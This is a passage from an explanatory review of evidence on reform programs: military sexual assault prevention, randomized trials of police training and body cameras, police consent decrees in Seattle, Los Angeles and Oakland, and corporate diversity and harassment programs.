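The fall between 2021 and 2023 came too early for the new prosecutors to have caused it, because the 2023 figures cover roughly the fiscal year that ended that September, three months before they took over. Publicity about the new law could have deterred some offenders in advance, but there is no direct evidence for that. The military was still hiring and training the first members of its prevention workforce. The 2021 survey, which used a new measure and took place during a pandemic, also found the highest rate for women in the series, so some decline was likely anyway. Increased attention from leaders after Guillén's murder may have helped, though the surveys can't separate its effect from those of other changes.

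The timing fits the next fall much better. Between 2023 and 2025, while the prosecutors and many of the prevention specialists were at work, prevalence among women dropped from 6.8% to 4.3%. Sexual harassment of women also fell, from 24.7% to 17.5%. But Klauberg and colleagues found that, in the same survey, the share of women who said they had experienced unwanted sexual contact before joining the military fell too, from 8.6% to 6.2%, which casts doubt on how much of these declines is real.

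No military reform can change what happened to people before they enlisted. Most women serving in 2025 had probably also been serving in 2023, so new recruits can hardly explain such a large drop in the pre-service rate. It seems more likely that women assaulted before enlisting had become less willing to answer the survey or to disclose the assault. Only 14.9% of active-duty members responded in 2025, about the same as in 2023, and the department's weighting can correct for rank or service but not fully for a reluctance to talk about assault. If disclosure did fall, it probably accounts for some of the drop in past-year assaults too. But the past-year rate fell by 37%, compared with 28% for the pre-service rate, so there may also be a real improvement.

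The prevalence of sexual assault among women fell by between 32% and 41% in the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, even though the services started from very different levels. Reforms across the whole military could have caused these similar declines, but so could a general change in willingness to disclose assaults.

*New Pentagon Report Claims Progress* (2026), a statement by the advocacy group Protect Our Defenders, suggests that fear of reporting may be lowering the numbers. Fear of filing an official report would not by itself lower a confidential survey's estimate, and slightly more women than in 2023 said they would trust the military to protect their privacy. But people who fear reporting may also distrust their employer's survey.

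The improvement in the reporting rate is doubtful too. Service members' reports fell from 7,266 in 2023 to 6,843 in 2025, and the rate rose from 25% to 33% only because the estimated number of victims fell faster. Some of those reports concern incidents from earlier years, which inflates the rate when assaults are declining. When asked directly in the survey, 34% of female victims and 16% of male victims said they had reported their worst incident, and neither share had changed since 2023.

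Even estimates of the overall scale differ. A letter from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs cites a Brown University report that estimated more than 75,500 assaults in 2021, over twice the Pentagon's figure.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration cut back the prevention work before anyone knew whether it was effective. The Associated Press' *Job cuts delay Pentagon plans to expand work on preventing military suicides* (2025) reported that personnel cuts would delay hiring at least 1,000 more prevention staff, though officials said that help for victims was so far unaffected. *We've Gone Backward* (Rutledge, Callahan and Burke, 2026) reported that the hiring drive had collapsed by December 2026. Pentagon leaders had cut the headquarters staff directing it by more than 40%.

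Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also dissolved the committee of outside experts that advised on preventing sexual misconduct, along with two others concerned with the safety of women in the services, Rutledge and colleagues reported. Protect Our Defenders says that the administration fired independent prosecutors and paused or canceled training in every branch. Good Morning America reported that Hegseth ordered a review of how the services handle discrimination complaints, and that the prevention office's director responded that the standard of proof for sexual harassment had not changed.

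The administration left parts of the campaign in place. In September 2025 the department exempted coordinators and victim advocates from its hiring freeze and authorized 100 extra positions for each military department and the National Guard. The special trial counsel kept their legal authority.

The cuts ended a five-year study of the prevention effort when it was close to producing results. For anyone trying to learn from the campaign, this was perhaps the most damaging cut. The next prevalence survey, due in 2027, can show whether assaults have risen since the cuts, but a military-wide average will be of little help in judging whether the specialists made a difference on the bases that had them.

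## Police training tested in field experiments

Police departments rarely train everyone at once, because some officers have to stay on patrol. This makes randomized trials practical. In a design called a stepped-wedge trial, researchers randomly choose the order in which districts are trained. Until everyone has taken the course, they compare trained officers with colleagues who are still waiting.

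### New York's class on implicit bias

In 2018 the New York City Police Department began teaching its 36,000 officers about implicit bias, meaning stereotypes that can influence people's judgment without their noticing. The eight-hour class covered the science of bias and ways to manage it, such as slowing down and checking one's own reactions. In *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD*, Worden, McLean and colleagues (2020) evaluated the class among nearly 15,000 officers, most of them on patrol. They arranged precincts and other commands into five pairs of groups and randomly chose which group in each pair would be trained first.

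The evaluators surveyed officers before the class on some days and after it on others. The share who agreed that stereotypes could influence their interactions without their awareness was 33% before the class and 55% after. Attitudes, such as concern about discrimination, changed less. Even after the class, only a little more than half of the officers would have passed the survey as an exam. In a follow-up survey 2 to 13 months later, which only 10% of trainees answered, 27% of respondents said they had tried to use the strategies frequently in the past month, 31% sometimes and 42% not at all.

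The evaluators then examined records of stops, frisks, searches, arrests, summonses and uses of force. If the class worked, racial and ethnic disparities should have narrowed first in the commands that took it first, but there was little sign of this. The evaluators also matched 1,973 officers' survey answers to their enforcement records to see whether the class had worked for those who understood it best or cared most about discrimination. It didn't seem to have. The few significant changes were among officers with less knowledge or motivation, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A later journal version, *Implicit Bias Training for Police* by Worden, Najdowski and colleagues, reported that none of the estimated training effects was statistically significant.

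The evaluation does not prove that the class had no effect. Its main weakness is that other changes in New York could easily have hidden a small effect. The city relaxed marijuana enforcement, a new law required officers to tell people that they could refuse certain searches, and a court-appointed monitor was pressing the department to record its stops properly. The class may also have addressed the wrong cause, since nobody has shown that implicit bias produces much of the disparity in enforcement. And neither the department nor the company that taught the class had named changed behavior as a goal, so by their standard it could succeed without affecting any stops.

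### Forty hours of practice for a few officers

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested a much longer course on far fewer people. Procedural justice means letting people have their say, making neutral decisions, treating people with respect and showing that one's motives are trustworthy. The researchers paired 28 patrol officers in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, by background and experience. They randomly chose one officer from each pair for a 40-hour course with role-playing and discussions of scenarios, followed by a one-hour refresher about three months later. The others got half a day of training on patrol tactics and data collection. For nine months, each group then patrolled 60 of 120 hot spots, which were residential street segments with a lot of crime, randomly divided between the groups.

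Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and coded 508 interactions with the public. Trained officers scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on procedural justice, a small to moderate effect, and were disrespectful much less often. They also made over 60% fewer arrests. Recorded crime at their hot spots was 14% lower than the trend at the comparison sites would predict, though calls from the public did not differ significantly. The drop in arrests therefore did not lead to more crime.

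Residents became less likely than people at the other hot spots to say that police harassed people or used too much force on their street. But the two groups barely differed in how fair or legitimate they thought the police were. One reason may be that untrained officers still accounted for roughly half of police time on the first group's streets.

Only 14 officers took the long course, and they knew when an observer was in the car. Canadian soldiers told auditors that they behaved better when they thought someone was watching, and police officers who have just taken a course on respect presumably know what an observer hopes to see. Arrests are better evidence, because the researchers counted them over the whole nine months. But the trained officers were also assigned to build trust as well as reduce crime, while the others focused only on crime, so the trial can't separate the effect of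 the course from that of the new assignment. In *Can training make policing fairer and more effective*, a summary for TheScienceBreaker, the researchers said their findings applied most directly to special units that work at hot spots.

### De-escalation in Louisville and Indianapolis

Training a whole department is a harder test, because it includes officers who would never have asked for the training. Louisville, Kentucky, trained 1,049 officers between February and November 2019 in a course called Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT). The course teaches officers how to handle people in crisis who don't have a gun. They learn to keep their distance, slow the encounter down, talk effectively and keep reassessing what to do. Louisville's version took two eight-hour days.

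For *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training* (2020), Engel, Corsaro and colleagues divided nine patrol divisions into three groups and randomized the order in which the groups were trained. They did not randomize individual officers because, as Engel explained in an interview with the Police Executive Research Forum, which developed the course, having trained and untrained officers work together would contaminate the experiment.

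The researchers counted the people officers used force against, excluding simple holds that caused no injury. The training was associated with a 28% fall in this number, a 26% fall in injuries to citizens and a 36% fall in injuries to officers. *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, an entry in CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of program evaluations, rates the course "Effective" based on this trial.

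However, Louisville's use of force had already been declining. It averaged about 51 cases a month from 2010 to 2014, 40 from 2015 to 2018, and 30 during the study, and the drops roughly coincided with changes to the department's policies. The staggered schedule should remove most of the influence of citywide changes, but with only three groups to randomize, a local event that coincided with the training could look like an effect of it. The figures also come from the department's own force reports, and officers who had just learned to avoid force may have become less inclined to report it. The injury figures come from the same incidents, so they are not an independent check.

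Indianapolis ran a second trial in 2022 and 2023 with 1,563 officers. Short of staff and money, the department cut the course to a single eight-hour day and dropped the scenario practice. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*, still found that the number of people subjected to force fell by 19.6% in the first year or so, and by 18.3% when they extended the follow-up to about 18 months. Injuries to the public fell by about a quarter, but injuries to officers didn't change significantly.

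Arrests also fell, by 15.3%, which makes the result harder to interpret because arrests often lead to force. Allowing for this, the researchers put the lower bound of the training's effect on force at 5%. The larger figure would be right if officers made fewer arrests because they had learned to settle encounters in other ways. If arrests fell for unrelated reasons, such as the shortage of officers, the effect is closer to 5%.

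The officers' opinions were a poor guide to how the training affected their conduct. In Indianapolis, most of the improvement in attitudes had faded four months after the course, while the reduction in force lasted. Attitudes toward people in crisis held up there but attitudes toward force did not, and the reverse was true in Louisville. A department that had relied on surveys could have concluded that the training wore off within months.

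Other recent results are similar, with exceptions. A stepped-wedge trial in an English police force (Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tested a redesigned national safety curriculum. Officers used less force without added risk to themselves, according to Tactical Science's *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers*. But McLean, Bussey and colleagues (2026), in *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication*, describe the evidence on such programs as mixed. City Journal's *Police De-Escalation Training* (2026) discusses the Louisville and Indianapolis results alongside a new experiment in Virginia Beach, and concludes that the training works "sometimes, in some ways."

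One problem is that de-escalation programs have little in common except the name. The Niskanen Center's *Reassessing Police De-Escalation Training* (2026) points out that there is no agreed definition of police de-escalation or of what training in it should contain. A police chief who buys a course with "de-escalation" in the title therefore can't assume it will do what ICAT did in Louisville.

### How Chicago's result shrank

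For a while, the most encouraging evidence on procedural justice came from Chicago. In *Procedural justice training reduces police use of force and complaints against officers* (2020), Wood, Tyler and Papachristos studied a one-day course for 8,480 officers. The city trained them in batches, so the researchers could compare the records of trained officers with those of officers still waiting. They estimated that the course reduced complaints by 10% and use of force by 6.4% over two years. These reductions were modest but impressive for one day of training in a department that size.

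The original researchers and two econometricians then published a correction, *Revised findings* (Wood, Tyler and colleagues, 2021). The first analysis had not properly adjusted for differences in the size of the batches of officers, so its estimates were inflated. With a corrected method, most estimates still pointed toward fewer complaints and less force, but the margins of error generally included no effect or a very small one, so the course may have helped a little or not at all.

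The other trials may have the same problem. Complaints and uses of force are rare for any one officer, so the estimated effect of a course can depend heavily on how researchers analyze the data. The Chicago result was corrected because the researchers were willing to reopen it, even though it had made their work well known.

### Washington's body cameras

A department can also monitor officers instead of training them. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) describes a trial of 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, some of whom were randomly assigned body cameras. It found that the cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on use of force, civilian complaints and other measures of policing. Expectations had been much higher. Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations* notes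 that the most-cited earlier experiment, in Rialto, California, had suggested that cameras had a calming effect.

Washington's trial was large, but officers with and without cameras worked near one another. The Association for Psychological Science's *DC Government Study Finds Body-Worn Cameras Have No Effect on Police* points out that officers without cameras may have behaved differently when a colleague was wearing one, which would hide an effect. The department's data also missed any force that officers did not report. If cameras made officers report more of the force they used, the data may not have shown a real decline.

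Still, a plausible explanation for the result is that supervisors watch little of the footage. Police departments collect far more than supervisors have time to watch, and they mostly look at it after a complaint or a serious incident. An officer who is curt or rough on an ordinary shift can reasonably expect that nobody will see the recording. The trial compared cameras with no cameras, so it did not test whether regular review, with consequences for what reviewers found, would have changed more.

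### Which differences matter

The contrast between teaching awareness and teaching skills fits the results fairly well. New York's officers learned a fact about their own minds and then had to work out what to do about it during a stop. The evaluators thought that applying the strategies well probably required practice, and the eight-hour training left no time for it. Louisville's officers learned specific things to do, such as stepping back. The two trials used the same basic design and had several researchers in common, including Engel and Corsaro, so differences in the researchers' methods or enthusiasm are unlikely to explain the different results.

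But the trials also measured different things. An officer's use of force is a single decision, and waiting can sometimes make force unnecessary. A racial disparity in arrests depends on where the department sends its officers, which offenses it pursues, who calls the police, and history, most of which an individual officer doesn't control. Skills training might also have failed to reduce New York's disparities. To test whether the type of training made the difference, an experiment would have to teach awareness to some officers and skills to others, then measure the same outcome for both groups.

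The programs differed in several other ways at once:

| Program | Hours | Scenario practice | Follow-up by supervisors | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, implicit bias | 8 | Little | Over half of sergeants raised it at roll call | None detected |
| Three cities, procedural justice | 40 | Yes | Built into the program, with a refresher | More respect, over 60% fewer arrests |
| Louisville, de-escalation | 16 | Yes | Infrequent | 28% less force |
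| Indianapolis, de-escalation | 8 | No | Infrequent | 5% to 20% less force |

Longer courses seem to work better. The longest course was followed by the largest changes, and Louisville's two days did better than Indianapolis's one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the trials were few and measured different outcomes. A 40-hour course for all of New York's officers would also take 1.44 million hours, or roughly 700 officers' full-time work for a year. That gives leaders who want to tell the public that everyone has been trained a reason to choose the eight-hour version.

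Indianapolis officers used less force after training that included no scenario exercises, which counts against the view that practice is essential. But the department had already introduced de-escalation in other courses, and fewer than half of the officers said that ICAT taught them anything new, so for many of them the day was closer to a reminder. Engel and colleagues suggest that practice may still matter for retention beyond 18 months, or in departments where de-escalation is less established.

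The evidence that supervisors matter is weak, though reformers often stress their importance. In New York, a quarter of sergeants said they had intervened with an officer whose performance called for it, but disparities did not detectably change. In Louisville, over 40% of officers said their immediate supervisor reinforced the training once a month or less, yet use of force still fell. In Indianapolis, officers who felt that supervisors and peers supported the training reported using its skills more often. The support may have encouraged them to use the skills, or officers who like a course may tend to think their colleagues like it too. Follow-up by supervisors probably helps when the training itself is useful, but it wasn't enough to make New York's class work.

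The two de-escalation trials give some reassurance that training can work beyond a handful of volunteers chosen for a special project. Louisville's officers were hardly a select group of enthusiasts. Only slightly more than a quarter agreed that their department was a good place to work, and 85% thought there was a good chance that someone would assault them on the job. If the results are right, training can change the conduct of officers who did not ask for it and have little affection for the leaders who ordered it.

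Both departments changed more than their training. Louisville had been revising its rules on force for years. Indianapolis added prompts to its force reports for officers to document the de-escalation tactics they used, so an officer who used none has to explain that in writing. No trial has separated the effect of such prompts from that of the training, but the prompts cost much less and remain in place after officers have forgotten what they were taught.

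## Police reform under court order

The departments in those trials chose their own training and could drop it at any time. A consent decree, a court-enforced settlement that binds an institution to specified reforms, takes away that choice. It often comes with an independent monitor, like the one who tracked the Canadian military's reforms.

### How a decree begins and ends

A 1994 law lets the US Justice Department investigate a police department for a "pattern or practice" of unlawful conduct and sue to change it. Investigators review records, policies and training, interview officers and residents, and ride along on patrol. They look for systemic problems and leave the prosecution of individual officers to others. The government has opened more than 70 such investigations, according to *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, economist Romaine Campbell's 2025 study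 of Seattle. In August 2010, a Seattle officer stopped his car and about five seconds later killed John T. Williams, a Native American woodcarver who was holding a carving knife. Civil rights groups asked for an investigation, and the Justice Department announced one in March 2011.

In December 2011, Justice Department investigators concluded that Seattle's police had a practice of using excessive force. After negotiations, the city entered a decree in July 2012 that required new policies and training on stops, weapons and force. If a city won't negotiate, the Justice Department can ask a court to order reforms. The department can also send a technical assistance letter recommending changes, which the city is free to ignore. The criminologist Goh (2020) notes that the George W. Bush administration preferred these letters.

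Once a decree is in force, the monitor tests compliance and reports to the judge. In Oakland, California, for example, one test required the police to finish 85% of investigations into serious misconduct within 180 days. Oversight is supposed to end when the department has passed every test and kept passing for a set period (a year in Oakland). The judge decides when that has happened, so a police chief can't simply declare the reform a success.

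### Los Angeles, 2001 to 2013

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) came under a decree after a decade of crises that began with the beating of Rodney King in 1991 and ended with a corruption scandal in its Rampart division. William Bratton became chief in 2002 and made full compliance one of his main goals, along with reducing crime and raising morale.

For *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree* (2009), the Harvard researchers Stone, Foglesong and Cole spent hundreds of hours observing the Los Angeles Police Department, analyzed its records, and surveyed residents, officers and people the police had recently arrested. They found that 83% of residents thought the department was doing a good or excellent job, and that the use of serious force had fallen every year since 2004.

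Officers were also doing more police work. Stops of pedestrians and drivers had doubled since 2002, and a larger share of them led to an arrest. Arrests had risen too, and prosecutors were filing felony charges in a larger share of cases, which suggests that the additional arrests weren't mostly for minor offenses. Recorded crime fell in every police division. Some officers said the decree inhibited them, but Stone and colleagues saw no sign of that in the records. But their comparison begins in 2002, three years after the Rampart scandal broke, so if officers had pulled back before then, part of the later increase in stops and arrests was a recovery.

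One of the department's new tools was a database called TEAMS II, which flags officers who draw more complaints or use force more often than their peers. Supervisors must then look into why. This requirement is much more specific than an order to supervise officers well.

The results were worse on race. More than two-thirds of Black and Hispanic residents rated the department good or excellent, but 10% of Black residents said that almost none of the officers they met treated them and their friends and families with respect. According to an OpEdNews commentary citing the Harvard report, the department upheld none of 1,200 complaints of racial profiling between 2003 and 2008. Many of these complaints were bound to fail because profiling is hard to prove in a single stop, but since none were upheld, the complaint system probably could not detect profiling.

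Bratton requested the study, and a private foundation that supports the department paid for it, according to Police Magazine's *Report Shows Gains by LAPD* (2009). NBC Los Angeles' *Study LAPD Capable of Improving* reported that he hoped to use it to persuade the judge to end the decree. The study had no comparison city, and it could not separate the decree's effect from Bratton's. But it does show that a large department can use less serious force while making more stops and arrests.

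### Oakland's 23 years

Oakland's oversight came from a private lawsuit, but it worked much like a Justice Department decree. In 2000 a rookie officer reported that four colleagues, known as the Riders, were beating people and planting evidence in a mostly Black part of the city. Prosecutors failed to convict three of them, and the fourth is a fugitive. The city paid 119 plaintiffs nearly $11 million and in January 2003 agreed to a settlement that eventually consisted of 51 tasks. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected the oversight to last five years at most, according to KTVU's *Oakland police in compliance with all 51 reforms*.

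Court oversight of Oakland's police department lasted 23 years, longer than that of any other American police department. In May 2022 Judge William Orrick found the department in substantial compliance and started a one-year trial period. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Placing City of Oakland into Sustainability Period* (2022) reduced the number of tasks under active review to 11 and the monitor's visits from monthly to quarterly. It also credited Chief LeRonne Armstrong's leadership. The next year the city fired Armstrong after an investigation found that he had covered up misconduct, which he denied, and the oversight continued.

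In May 2026 the monitor reported that the department had met all 51 requirements at once for the first time. By September the department had fallen below the 85% threshold for timely investigations. The chief told Judge Orrick that many of the late cases were complex shootings by officers. Some civil rights groups asked for at least another year of oversight, but the plaintiffs' lawyers did not oppose release, and Orrick ended the oversight on September 29, according to ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026).

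Some evidence suggests that conduct improved. KTVU found that lawsuits over excessive force and wrongful death had fallen steeply since 2003. According to its report *Oakland police payouts for misconduct plummet in last 5 years*, the city paid $57 million in misconduct cases from 2001 to 2011 and $35 million from 2011 to 2021. The Riders settlement accounts for about half of that difference. Without it, payouts still fell by roughly a quarter, before adjusting for inflation.

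Complaints are a worse guide. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told KQED that for much of the period, the department ruled most of them "unfounded," meaning its investigation had clearly shown the allegation to be untrue.

The most obvious explanation for Los Angeles finishing so much sooner is stable leadership. Bratton ran the LAPD for seven years, while Oakland had 16 chiefs under oversight. The monitor credited Oakland's progress in the final stage largely to Mayor Barbara Lee, who became personally involved. But outside scrutiny caused some of Oakland's turnover, since a chief who has covered something up is more likely to lose the job when outsiders are looking. The two settlements also had different tests and judges, so the length of oversight does not reliably measure how badly either department behaved.

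### Comparing departments

*Police consent decrees and section 1983 civil rights litigation* (Powell, Meitl and Worrall, 2017) examined 23 jurisdictions over time that the Justice Department had targeted. It counted suits under Section 1983, the federal law that lets people sue officials for violating their rights, and found that federal intervention "may be associated with modest reductions" in the risk of such suits. Lawsuit counts, like counts of official complaints, miss the many victims who never file. But the police don't control the process, so the numbers are harder for a department to manipulate.

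Goh studied police killings in more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, including 36 that had some federal intervention. Official counts missed about half of these deaths, so Goh used Fatal Encounters, a database compiled from news reports, public records and volunteers' research.

| Federal action | Change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Investigation | 27% fewer |
| Consent decree without a monitor | No significant change |
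| Consent decree with a monitor | 29% fewer |
| Technical assistance letter | 85% more |

The pattern suggests that a court order does little unless someone checks that the department follows it. Goh thinks departments may see a letter as a mild punishment and change nothing. That could explain why deaths didn't fall, but it hardly explains why they nearly doubled.

These estimates are fragile. Only 36 departments had any intervention, so each row is based on a small number of them, and a few deaths in one city could change the result. Investigations also usually follow a notorious use of force, so regression to the mean would likely have produced some decline anyway. The departments that received letters are a partial check on that, because they had been investigated too and their numbers went up. But the Justice Department did not assign letters and monitors at random. Goh's results therefore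 suggest that monitors help, but they are weak evidence of how much.

The Center for American Progress (2021), a liberal think tank, reports from its own analysis that violent crime fell in 10 jurisdictions that completed reform agreements. Violent crime also fell in most of the United States over the same decades, and places that finished their reforms may have been better run to begin with.

### Investigations after viral incidents

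A decree that reduces police violence could still do harm if officers respond by doing less police work. In *Policing the Police* (2020), the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer examined this by comparing crime before and after federal and state investigations. On average, investigations reduced homicides and total crime unless they followed a viral incident of deadly force, in which case crime rose sharply. Devi and Fryer estimated that the investigations that followed viral incidents, in a handful of cities, caused almost 900 additional homicides and almost 34,000 additional felonies.

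Their leading explanation is that officers abruptly stopped engaging with the public. In Chicago, encounters between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the announcement.

If those estimates are right, the harm far outweighs the benefits in Goh's study. Police kill roughly 1,000 people a year nationwide, so even a large reduction in such deaths in a few cities could not make up for 900 homicides. A fall in complaints or uses of force would also be much weaker evidence of better conduct, since officers who avoid people have fewer chances to mistreat them. The investigations that went wrong followed public scandals, which makes them the kind that a conduct campaign most resembles.

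The effects of an investigation are hard to separate from those of public outrage. A viral video may itself make officers withdraw or residents stop cooperating. In January 2016, a month after the federal investigation was announced, Chicago also began requiring much longer paperwork for each stop. Campbell cites Ba and Rivera (2024), who argue that earlier studies confused the effects of oversight with those of public outrage. They found that oversight without outrage could reduce misconduct without affecting crime or the amount of policing.

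Seattle is a useful test because there was little public outrage before its investigation. Campbell compared neighborhoods within the city, and Seattle with other cities. Officers made 24% fewer stops on their own initiative during the investigation, but serious crime did not detectably change, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2% to 3%. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up 55% of stops before the investigation but over 90% of the decline, so officers apparently cut back on the stops that did least to prevent crime. The reduction was larger in minority neighborhoods, where stops stayed below their earlier level after the investigation ended.

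This result shows that policing can decrease without crime rising, but it doesn't refute Devi and Fryer. A 24% cut in stops is much smaller than a cut of almost 90% in encounters, and Seattle is one mostly white city. Campbell also had no complaint data for the period, so we can't tell from the study whether misconduct fell. The evidence so far suggests that investigations are fairly safe when there is no public outrage. When there is, the risk of a surge in crime is serious enough that any favorable verdict on decrees has to exclude those cases for now.

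### Learning to pass the test

Critics of decrees also argue that departments learn to satisfy the monitor's checklist. Several tasks in Oakland's settlement, *Negotiated Settlement Agreement with Stipulations*, for example, specify how to classify a complaint, how to contact the person who made it and how investigators should disclose possible bias. A department could do all of this perfectly and still reject every complaint, and the LAPD's record on racial profiling looks much like that.

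Outside expectations can also influence how a department measures its own reforms, as *Institutional isomorphism and the federal consent decree* (2016) found in a case study of the LAPD's Audit Division. In Seattle, arrest reports became 26% longer after the federal investigation. Better records help supervisors and courts, but officers may also have been writing more to protect themselves.

Some of the procedures still matter in their own right. A victim whose complaint goes unaddressed for two years has a real grievance, and a database that identifies officers who often use force gives supervisors information they can act on. An outside monitor is also harder to fool than the trainers and commanders who assessed themselves during Operation Honour. But someone still has to measure force, stops and public opinion separately from the procedures. This was done in Los Angeles, but at the police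 chief's request.

There is less evidence on what happens after the monitor leaves. In 2009, Stone and colleagues said they could not tell in advance whether the improvements in Los Angeles would last. The LAPD reported that its most serious category of force declined in 2024, but this is the department's own count, and a one-year change more than a decade after the decree is almost no evidence about the decree's lasting effect. Goh notes that other researchers have doubted whether reforms survive once decrees close. Oakland's slip on timely investigations, though small, is not encouraging, because it came while the monitor was still there.

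### The federal withdrawal in 2025

On May 21, 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice moved to dismiss its cases against Louisville and Minneapolis, where the Biden administration had negotiated decrees. It also closed investigations of the Louisiana State Police and of police in Phoenix, Trenton, Memphis, Mount Vernon and Oklahoma City. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that the department retracted its earlier findings of unconstitutional policing, including racial discrimination, in all eight places. The first Trump administration had already restricted new decrees in 2018.

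The department justified the retraction by saying that the earlier findings had wrongly treated statistical disparities as intentional discrimination and relied on incomplete data. Harmeet Dhillon, who leads its civil rights division, doubted that the agreements could be defended in court, according to the Daily Herald. Senator Cory Booker's office replied that impartial investigators had systematically reviewed the evidence. The objection about disparities has some merit, since they can have causes other than bias, as in New York. But the retraction covered all the findings, and a finding of excessive force does not depend on comparing racial groups.

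The department also objected to the expense, saying compliance with the two decrees could have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Oakland paid its monitors at least $16.7 million between 2003 and 2019, according to *Judge*, a KTVU story (Fernandez, 2019). That is about $1 million a year, or $2.50 per resident, and the fall in misconduct payouts after the first decade may have covered it. But a department also has to pay for new databases, training and the staff who document compliance, and nobody has shown that savings on lawsuits cover those as well.

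Dhillon also objected that decrees take control of policing from local communities and give it to "unelected and unaccountable bureaucrats." Supporters reply that local voters have no right to let their police violate the Constitution. The Bulwark's *Consent Decrees for Police Reform* accepts both concerns, because local knowledge is also crucial to good policing. City leaders often agree to the reforms, and Seattle's police chief asked federal investigators to make their inquiry "as wide as possible." But a mayor who signs a decree binds later mayors. After 23 years, many of Oakland's voters had never had a say in the settlement governing their police.

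Neither Louisville's nor Minneapolis's federal decree had taken effect, so the two cities offer no evidence on whether reforms outlast a monitor. Smart Cities Dive reported that both mayors said they would continue the reforms anyway. Minneapolis also had a separate court-enforceable agreement with Minnesota's human rights department. Louisville had no such agreement, so the reforms its leaders had been about to accept as a court order became a promise that the city could revise or abandon.

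## Corporate harassment and diversity programs

Unlike Louisville's police reforms, corporate programs against harassment and discrimination are mostly voluntary from the start, although companies often adopt them with lawsuits in mind. The sociologists Dobbin and Kalev (2020) report in *Harvard Business Review* that by 1997, 95% of American companies had a grievance procedure for harassment and 75% had mandatory training for all employees. Companies adopted these programs in different years, so researchers could study how the workforce changed afterwards in hundreds of workplaces.

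### Who becomes a manager after a diversity program

Larger private employers in the United States must report to the government each year how many men and women of each race they employ in nine broad job categories, including management. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, combined these reports for 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a telephone survey that asked personnel managers when each program had begun. They compared each workplace with its own past, so permanent differences between workplaces, such as a hospital and a chemical plant, can't explain the results. They also allowed for national changes from year to year and controlled for factors including size, lawsuits and the labor force in the workplace's state and industry.

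The table shows how the odds that a manager came from each group changed after a workplace adopted a program. The odds are the group's share of managers divided by everyone else's share. A dash means no statistically significant change.

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
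| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programs | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programs | – | +24% | – |

Affirmative action plans (which set yearly goals for employing women and minorities), committees and diversity staff had the most consistent results. All three make a particular person or group responsible for progress. By 2002, 63% of the workplaces had an affirmative action plan and 39% had diversity training, but only 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time diversity staff.

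The gains were small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, white women went from 23% of managers to about 26%, and Black women from 1.4% to 1.8%. The government puts the lowest managers and executives in the same category, so the study can't show whether anyone became an executive.

Diversity training worked better in companies with federal contracts. After it began, the odds in those companies rose by about 11% for white women and 9% for Black men, while in other companies they fell by about 9% for white women and 11% for Black women. Contractors have to write affirmative action plans and usually assign someone to carry them out, which may have given their managers more reason to act on the training. But having a contract had no measurable benefit by itself. White women and Black men made gains after the government reviewed a contractor's compliance, and all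 three groups made gains after a discrimination lawsuit. These results fit the evidence that police consent decrees work better with a monitor.

Companies chose when to adopt these programs, so a new chief executive who wanted more women in management might set up a committee and promote women in the same year, making the committee look more effective than it was. Kalev and colleagues reran the analysis using only workplaces that adopted a given program at some point, and added variables to catch unrecorded events two or three years before adoption, such as a looming lawsuit. The results held up. This makes it less likely that the effects appeared only because adopters were more progressive companies, but a change of leadership at the same time as the committee's creation could still account for some of the effect.

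### Three harassment programs

*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) applied the same approach to 805 companies over the same period. It studied grievance procedures, through which victims file formal complaints, and two kinds of training. Employee training typically covers the law, forbidden behavior and punishments. Manager training teaches managers to recognize signs of harassment, step in and use the complaint process.

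The effects depended on how many of a workplace's managers were already women and differed between groups of women. The table shows where each group's share of management rose or fell after a company adopted a program.

| Group | Grievance procedure | Training for managers | Training for employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | Possible fall where over 37.5% of managers were women | Rise where under 16.7% were women | Fall where over 37.5% were women |
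| Black women | Fall where under 6.7% were women | Rise where over 37.5% were women | No clear change |
| Hispanic women | Fall where under 6.7% were women, rise where over 37.5% were | Rise where over 37.5% were women | No clear change |
| Asian American women | Fall where under 37.5% were women | Rise where over 37.5% were women | No clear change |

Training for managers had the best results. The number of white women in management rose by an estimated 16% in workplaces where almost all managers were men, and the numbers of Black, Hispanic and Asian American women rose by 14% to 16% where many managers were women. Grievance procedures did the most harm to minority women in workplaces run almost entirely by men. Neither kind of training made grievance procedures work better.

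Dobbin and Kalev argue that women managers are more likely than men to believe a complaint and less likely to resent training, so minority women benefit when more managers are women. White women are the largest group of women in management, and once they become numerous, men may see them as a threat and resist. Their explanation is plausible, but a theory in which women managers help one group and provoke a backlash against another can fit many patterns. The study also produced 48 estimates (three programs, four groups and four levels of women in management), of which two or three would look significant by chance alone. The average effect of manager training, which was positive and significant for white, Black and Asian American women, is more reliable than any single estimate.

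### Suspects, retaliation and responsibility

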